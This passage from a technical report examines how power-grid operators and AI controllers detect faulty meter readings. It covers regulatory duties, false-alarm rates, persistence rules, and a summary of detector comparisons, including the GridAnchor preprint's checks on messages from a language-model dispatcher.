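Transmission operators must also have criteria for the quality of their analysis. NERC's examples are whether the calculation converges and how far its results differ from the measurements. These criteria would have covered MISO's failure at 12:15. The age of the latest solution would have revealed the missing trigger, but it is not among NERC's examples, although operators can add it. A separate monitor must also tell operators when the alarm software fails. As with fallbacks and shared sensors, the monitor must not fail at the same time as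 the software.

All these duties concern information for human operators. The standard doesn't specify what an automatic controller should do with a bad reading, and a battery at a local substation would normally fall outside its scope because a distribution company runs it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A reversed meter is such a fault. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, so whether Article 15 applies to a controller depends largely on whether it counts as one. Software that only decides when a battery can earn the most may not count, but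 that is much harder to argue for software whose failure could endanger people or property.

These duties will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law postponing the high-risk duties had entered into force. Article 15 leaves the technical detail open, so a designer cannot tell from the Act alone whether a balance check is enough.

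The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about fallbacks, but it is expressly voluntary. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to:

- provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI
- set thresholds for leaving the AI system, for example when its outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements
- make sure that a failing AI system does not disrupt critical operations
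- write the ways of bypassing or replacing it into their safety and emergency procedures
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop

It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

A threshold on the controller's outputs would not detect the reversed meter, because charging at 2 MW is an ordinary command and the transformer appears to have spare capacity based on the feeder meter readings. CISA also recommends logging and monitoring the inputs, and suggests using alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. Following that advice at the substation would mean comparing the feeder meters with the substation meter before the battery starts to charge.

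## How many errors physical checks catch, and how many false alarms they raise

A control centre that collects 10,000 readings every four seconds and tests each one once makes 216 million checks a day:

10,000 × 86,400 ÷ 4 = 216,000,000

If one correct reading in a million fails its check, the operators get 216 false alarms a day, or nine an hour. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* cites a guideline of no more than six alarms an hour for each operator in an industrial plant. The magazine Chemical Engineering, summarising three publications on alarm management, puts the manageable maximum at 12. Nine false alarms an hour would use up most or all of that allowance, leaving little or no room for real alarms.

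Error rates that look low in a research paper are far too high at this volume. *SRLR* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.68% for its method, which recovers the rules inside industrial controllers to detect attacks. At 216 million checks a day, that rate would produce about 1.5 million false alarms. Real faults add alarms too, since a reversed meter can fail its check at every reading, 21,600 times a day. The software should therefore raise one alarm per fault, not one per failed check.

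People who get too many false alarms learn to ignore alarms. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) collects figures from other fields. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and can't deal with 67% of them. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and staff respond measurably more slowly to the real ones.

### Tolerance and missed faults

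A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more faults through. Suppose a utility has 1,000 substations like the three-feeder one and checks the power balance at each of them every four seconds, or 21.6 million times a day. Each of the four meters has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 MW, so the mismatch has a standard deviation of 0.2 MW. The last three columns show the chance that a single check catches a fault on feeder C:

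| Tolerance | False alarms a day | Offset of 0.3 MW | Blown fuse (mismatch 0.67 MW) | One current transformer reversed (1.33 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 268,000 | 16% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 MW | 58,000 | 7% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 MW | 1,400 | 0.6% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 1.0 MW | 12 | 0.02% | 5% | 95% |

Doubling the tolerance from 0.5 to 1.0 MW cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20,000, but a single check is then unlikely to catch the blown fuse. A fully reversed meter, with a mismatch of 4.0 MW, fails the check at every tolerance in the table.

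### Waiting for several failures in a row

Most broken meters stay broken, whereas random errors change from one reading to the next, so software can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after several failures in a row. With a tolerance of 0.6 MW, a correct set of readings fails one check in 370. If the errors are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is about one in 50 million, or one false alarm every two or three days across all 1,000 substations.

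Waiting for three failures in a row delays the alarm. At this tolerance, the blown fuse takes an average of eight checks, or about half a minute, to produce them. With a tolerance of 1.0 MW and an alarm on the first failure, detection would take an average of 21 checks, or nearly a minute and a half. The tighter tolerance with a persistence rule therefore catches this fault sooner and raises fewer false alarms.

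That advantage depends on the errors being independent. If one feeder's reading always arrives late, the balance stays off for as long as the load rises, so three failures in a row are hardly less likely than one. Waiting also does more harm when readings are infrequent. If they arrive every 15 minutes, the third failure comes half an hour after the first, during which the battery can take in another 1 MWh through an overloaded transformer. By contrast, *Real-Time State Estimation in Smart Grids over 5G Networks* (2026) describes a laboratory test with 50 readings a second, in which a residual test needed 40 readings, or 0.8 seconds, to detect a fault.

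Frozen meters take the longest to confirm because many quantities naturally stay steady for a while. *Operational machine learning for park-scale irrigation to support urban cooling* (2025) treats a soil sensor as stuck only when its reading has changed by less than 1% in 120 hours. Soil dries slowly, so the delay may do little harm in a park. Under the same rule, a battery controller that acts every 15 minutes would use a frozen value 480 times before the meter was flagged.

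### GridAnchor's test of three agents

GridAnchor, a preprint by Bahi and Masrur, is one of the most detailed recent comparisons of detectors for AI-run grids. It tests the detectors on false statements that agents pass to one another. The simulation uses a rural 20 kV feeder with 96 loads, a combined peak load of 10.6 MW, and 45.7 MW of renewable generation that the controller can curtail. Without control, at least one voltage would leave the permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal in 31% of the 15-minute steps.

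Three agents work in sequence. The forecaster predicts the load and the available renewable power at every busbar. The estimator combines these predictions with the measurements to estimate the voltage at every busbar, since only 16 have voltage meters. The dispatcher, a small language model, then sets the battery power and curtailment in six zones, and outputs its predictions of the highest voltage and total curtailment.

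Bahi and Masrur corrupted the messages with eight types of error. These included the wrong units, inverted signs, old messages, swapped values and drift described earlier, as well as invented values and statements by the dispatcher that contradicted its own commands. They counted a statement as wrong only if it differed from the true value by more than a tolerance, such as 1% of the nominal voltage or 10% of a device's rated power.

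### How GridAnchor controls false alarms

GridAnchor gives every statement a score for how suspicious it is. To decide which scores deserve an alarm, the software compares them with the scores of statements known to be correct:

p = (1 + correct statements with a score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all correct statements on file)

If 999 correct statements are on file and four of them scored at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Raising an alarm whenever p is 1% or less should flag about 1% of correct statements, provided future correct statements resemble those on file. This technique, called conformal calibration, does not require the errors to follow a normal distribution.

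When all the agents behaved normally, the false-alarm rates were close to their targets, at 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% for targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. But when another statement at the same step was wrong, 16.7% of the correct statements failed at the 5% level, because a false value also disturbs the comparisons that involve its neighbours. The least-squares fit at the substation similarly spread feeder C's error across feeders A and B.

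Each kind of statement also needed its own calibration. In a trial that pooled all six kinds, the overall false alarm rate was 5.00%, but the rates for individual kinds ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. Similarly, a utility that used one threshold for every meter could have an acceptable overall rate while a few meters raised false alarms much more often.

The agents make roughly 300 statements at each step, so GridAnchor uses a further procedure to choose which to flag. When it flagged anything, on average 85% of the statements it flagged were actually correct. The flags are much more reliable for identifying a bad message than for finding the bad value within it.

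### Precision, recall and the detection results

Recall is the share of wrong messages that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are wrong. A looser threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the detector separates wrong messages from correct ones. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.037 here for one that guessed at random, because 3.7% of the messages were wrong.

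| Detector | Method | Wrong messages caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rules | Fixed ranges, renewable output limits and rate-of-change limits | 71.7% | 0.742 |
| Least-squares residual test | Fits a grid model to the statements and measurements | 57.6% | 0.576 |
| Simulation check | Calculates the power flows that the forecast and commands imply | 56.1% | 0.458 |
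| Autoencoder | Neural network that reconstructs normal messages | 77.4% | 0.837 |
| Self-consistency check | Repeats the agents' work with other models or random samples | 67.8% | 0.830 |
| Self-consistency check with tolerances | Same, but ignores deviations within the tolerance | 86.2% | 0.874 |
| GridAnchor | Neural network that scores physical residuals | 81.4% | 0.846 |

The simple rules did better than the least-squares test mainly on forecasts. A wrong forecast for one busbar hardly affects the measurements, but a range check can still reject an absurd value. The least-squares test did slightly better on voltage estimates.

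GridAnchor's lead over the autoencoder and the best self-consistency check's lead over GridAnchor are both too small to be reliable. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because GridAnchor had learned the tolerances from its training data, while the ordinary self-consistency check reacted to every deviation, even harmless ones. Physics helped most with the dispatcher's messages, where GridAnchor's area was 0.905 and no other detector exceeded 0.753.

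The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. Out of 1,000 messages in this test, 37 were wrong. GridAnchor would catch about 30 of them and flag about 10 correct messages, so three flags out of four would be right. If only one message in 10,000 were wrong, a million messages would contain 100 wrong ones. GridAnchor would catch 81 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

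GridAnchor missed most old messages because a message from an hour or a day earlier can be consistent with itself, like the frozen snapshot of the substation. Its area for this type alone was 0.224. It also missed most of the load errors that the forecaster made on its own, flagging 26.9% of them at the 5% level. The self-consistency check flagged even fewer, 19.4%, because its five forecasters were trained on the same data and tended to make the same mistakes.

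Slow drift was also hard to detect, with an area of 0.438. In one trial, leaving drift out of the training data reduced the area from 0.90 to 0.24. GridAnchor's neural network therefore needed training examples of drift as well as the residuals.

### Repairing the commands

Bahi and Masrur also let the agents run the simulated feeder for 16 days, with about 126 injected errors, and repeated this three times. They counted bus-steps, each of which is one busbar during one 15-minute step. Without protection, 0.07% of bus-steps, or roughly 100 per run, were outside the voltage band, compared with none when GridAnchor was used.

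When GridAnchor flags a forecast, it substitutes the last value that passed and runs the estimator again. It replaces any voltage estimates that still look wrong with its own reconstructions, then requests a new command from the dispatcher. If the new command also fails, an optimiser makes the smallest change to it that keeps the predicted voltages inside the band, with a margin for error.

Bahi and Masrur first calculated that margin from accurate voltage estimates, which gave 0.17% of nominal voltage. This covered only a third of the actual errors at the steps that needed repair, because the estimates at those steps were often poor. When they recalculated it from repaired steps, the margin was 0.67% and covered 95.6% of the errors on the test days, but only 84% while an error in the forecaster or estimator was active.

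Simpler detectors came close to GridAnchor's results when they triggered the same repairs. The least-squares test and the simulation check each left 0.0002% of bus-steps outside the band, or about one bus-step across all three runs. The plausibility rules left 0.0022%. None of these results differed from GridAnchor's by a statistically significant amount over 16 days.

A safety filter that had no detector and corrected every command also kept every voltage within limits, but it curtailed 50.0 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 32.7 MWh for GridAnchor. In this simulation, the repair step was enough to protect the voltages, and good detection mainly reduced wasted energy.

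GridAnchor queried the dispatcher again in 18.9% of steps, or about 18 times a day. An operator would soon tire of that many calls about one feeder, but software can easily repeat a calculation. A check can therefore have a much higher false-alarm rate if it triggers a simple automatic response than if it calls a person.

Of 257 errors injected early in the chain, into the forecaster or estimator, only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's messages.

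These results are indirect evidence about faulty sensors, because GridAnchor tests the agents' statements and mostly assumes the measurements are correct. The simulated meters had small random errors and some missing values, but none was reversed or frozen. If the substation meter were reversed, correct forecasts would not match its readings, and GridAnchor might replace them. The same simulation model determined which statements counted as wrong, and the tests used no field measurements.

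### Direct tests of faulty readings

In *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, Liang (2026) used hourly electricity readings from 12 American buildings. He inserted known faults into the 2016 data, ran 20 checks on the data, and trained forecasting models on the result. The first version of the checks made the forecasts 25% worse than leaving the faults in. It had removed 22,033 readings, of which only 19 were inserted faults.

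The rest were original readings, and many were evidently normal. One meter was so coarse that it often repeated the same value for hours, so the rule for stuck sensors removed 97.9% of its readings for the year. The rule also removed night and weekend readings from other buildings, where the values stayed constant because the buildings were idle. Liang then used each building's own history to set how long a value could repeat before the rule removed it. This limit was just above the length of 99.9% of the building's normal runs of equal values.

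The second version worked much better. Faults in 1.6% of the training data affected the gradient-boosting forecaster most among the three learned models, raising its error to 4.4 times that of repeating last week's values. The checks and repairs brought its error back to about the level for clean data. The checks still flagged thousands of original readings, and there is no independent record of which of those were wrong.

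Meter data of this kind contain many faults even before anyone adds artificial ones. Liang cites a manual review of 1,413 electricity meters from the same collection, in which reviewers judged 1.66% of the readings anomalous. If a check caught 80% of these anomalies and wrongly flagged 1% of the normal readings, about 57% of its alarms would be correct. A transmission operator with well-maintained meters would have fewer faults to find, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

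Two further studies tested learned detectors. *Tureis* (2026) applied a neural network to sensors in smart homes. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on recorded data from a sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels. The detectors ranged from decades-old statistical methods to neural networks. Each could flag at most 0.1% of normal readings, or about three false alarms a day with a reading every 30 seconds. Blakely designed the disturbances as attacks, but several resemble ordinary sensor faults.

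| Fault | Rules on building meters (Liang) | Neural network in smart homes (*Tureis*) | Best statistical method / best neural network on the sodium loop (Blakely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative value | 100% | – | – |
| Unit wrong by a factor of 100 | 100% | – | – |
| False zeros for 8 hours | 98% | – | – |
| Spike | 93% | Hardest of six fault types | – |
| Stuck value | 68% | Harder if the value is normal | 100% / 10%, far from normal values |
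| Drift | – | 100% | 100% / 10%, with dropouts |
| Growing noise | – | 100%, for high noise | 100% / 0% |
| Old readings replayed | – | – | 0% / 0% |

A dash means there is no comparable figure for that combination. Percentages in different columns can't be ranked against each other, because the sensors, fault sizes and false-alarm rates differ. For example, Liang's 100% for wrong units applies to readings multiplied by 100. A doubled meter ratio would be much harder to detect.

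Rules work well when a value is absurd or jumps suddenly. Drift may never produce such a value, but it affects a long run of readings, which a learned detector can pick up. A spike affects only a short run, which is why the smart-home network was worst at detecting spikes.

Stuck values are hard for both to detect. Three of Liang's buildings normally repeat the same value for so long that the calibrated limits were 62, 73 and 1,371 hours, and an eight-hour fault there could not trigger the rule. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026) describes the same problem in seven years of water-meter data, where a stalled counter and an idle building produce identical numbers. On feeder C, the substation meter would eventually reveal a stuck value, because the balance fails once the real load differs from the frozen value by more than the tolerance.

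Some learned and statistical detectors miss certain errors because of what they measure. One of Blakely's methods scores how fast readings change. A constant offset leaves the differences between readings unchanged, so the method did no better than chance at detecting one. It gave a frozen sensor a slightly lower suspicion score than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor's readings always contain some noise. Detectors that compared the values themselves found the frozen sensor easily.

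Blakely also tested a limit alarm, the simplest rule. It never raised a false alarm but detected almost nothing until the disturbances were very large. Even in the most severe group, it flagged a median of only 11% of the disturbed readings.

### Faulty measurements in simulated grids

Grid studies have fewer results by fault type. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested slow drift, a gradually growing error, in simulated measurements of a 118-bus grid. A test based on relations between measurements caught every case at moderate speeds, even where a test based on changes over time began to fail. At the slowest speed, 0.02 degrees per step, the first test caught only 48% of cases. Both tests were set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would be too high to use with 216 million checks a day.

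Other studies measure how much bad readings worsen an estimate. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) corrupted 10% to 50% of the inputs to a learned state estimator. The estimator's errors rose considerably, but stayed low when a statistical check was run on the inputs first. This supports checking data before a learned model uses them.

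*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) tripled the power readings at one busbar. This badly distorted an ordinary least-squares fit, while a neural network with physical constraints stayed accurate at most busbars. But the least-squares fit lacked the step for removing bad data that it would have in normal use, and the test did not cover several faulty meters at once.

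Rules can find only the faults that affect the measurements they check. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of the SWaT water testbed in which mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks, because the others affected unmetered stages or stayed within normal noise. INVARLLM's rules caught 29 of 36 on the same testbed, so detection depends on the rules and alarm method as well as the meters.

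### Why simulated results may not carry over

Simulated detection rates can be far too optimistic. Blakely applied the same types of disturbance to a simulated chemical plant and to the sodium loop. The best neural network flagged 100% of the readings affected by drift in the simulator, but only 10% on the real loop. The statistical methods caught the drift on both. The two plants are different processes, so simulation may not fully explain the gap. Both ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects that neural networks might do better on plants that often start up, shut down or change their mode of operation.

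Learned detectors can also fail when the grid changes. *EvEMTBench* (2026), which tests the detection of short circuits and similar electrical faults, found that models applied to an unfamiliar family of grids flagged nearly everything, including almost all the normal periods. When the network changes, a power balance needs new terms but no new training data.

Much of the other grid research provides little evidence of how well physical checks work. In *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning*, Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026) trained a classifier to separate attacks from natural disturbances such as line faults. It did this well, but a broken meter is neither an attack nor a natural disturbance. According to the review *Anomaly Detection and Data Repair for Smart Meter Data in Smart Cities*, most learned detectors for smart meters do not include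 physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

None of these studies tested a constraint engine in front of a working grid controller. A utility could count false alarms by running the checks for a few months without letting them block anything and investigating each alarm. Missed faults are harder to count because they raise no alarm. To estimate them, the utility would have to insert faults into copies of its own records, including faults that produce ordinary-looking readings, such as 0.67 MW on feeder C.
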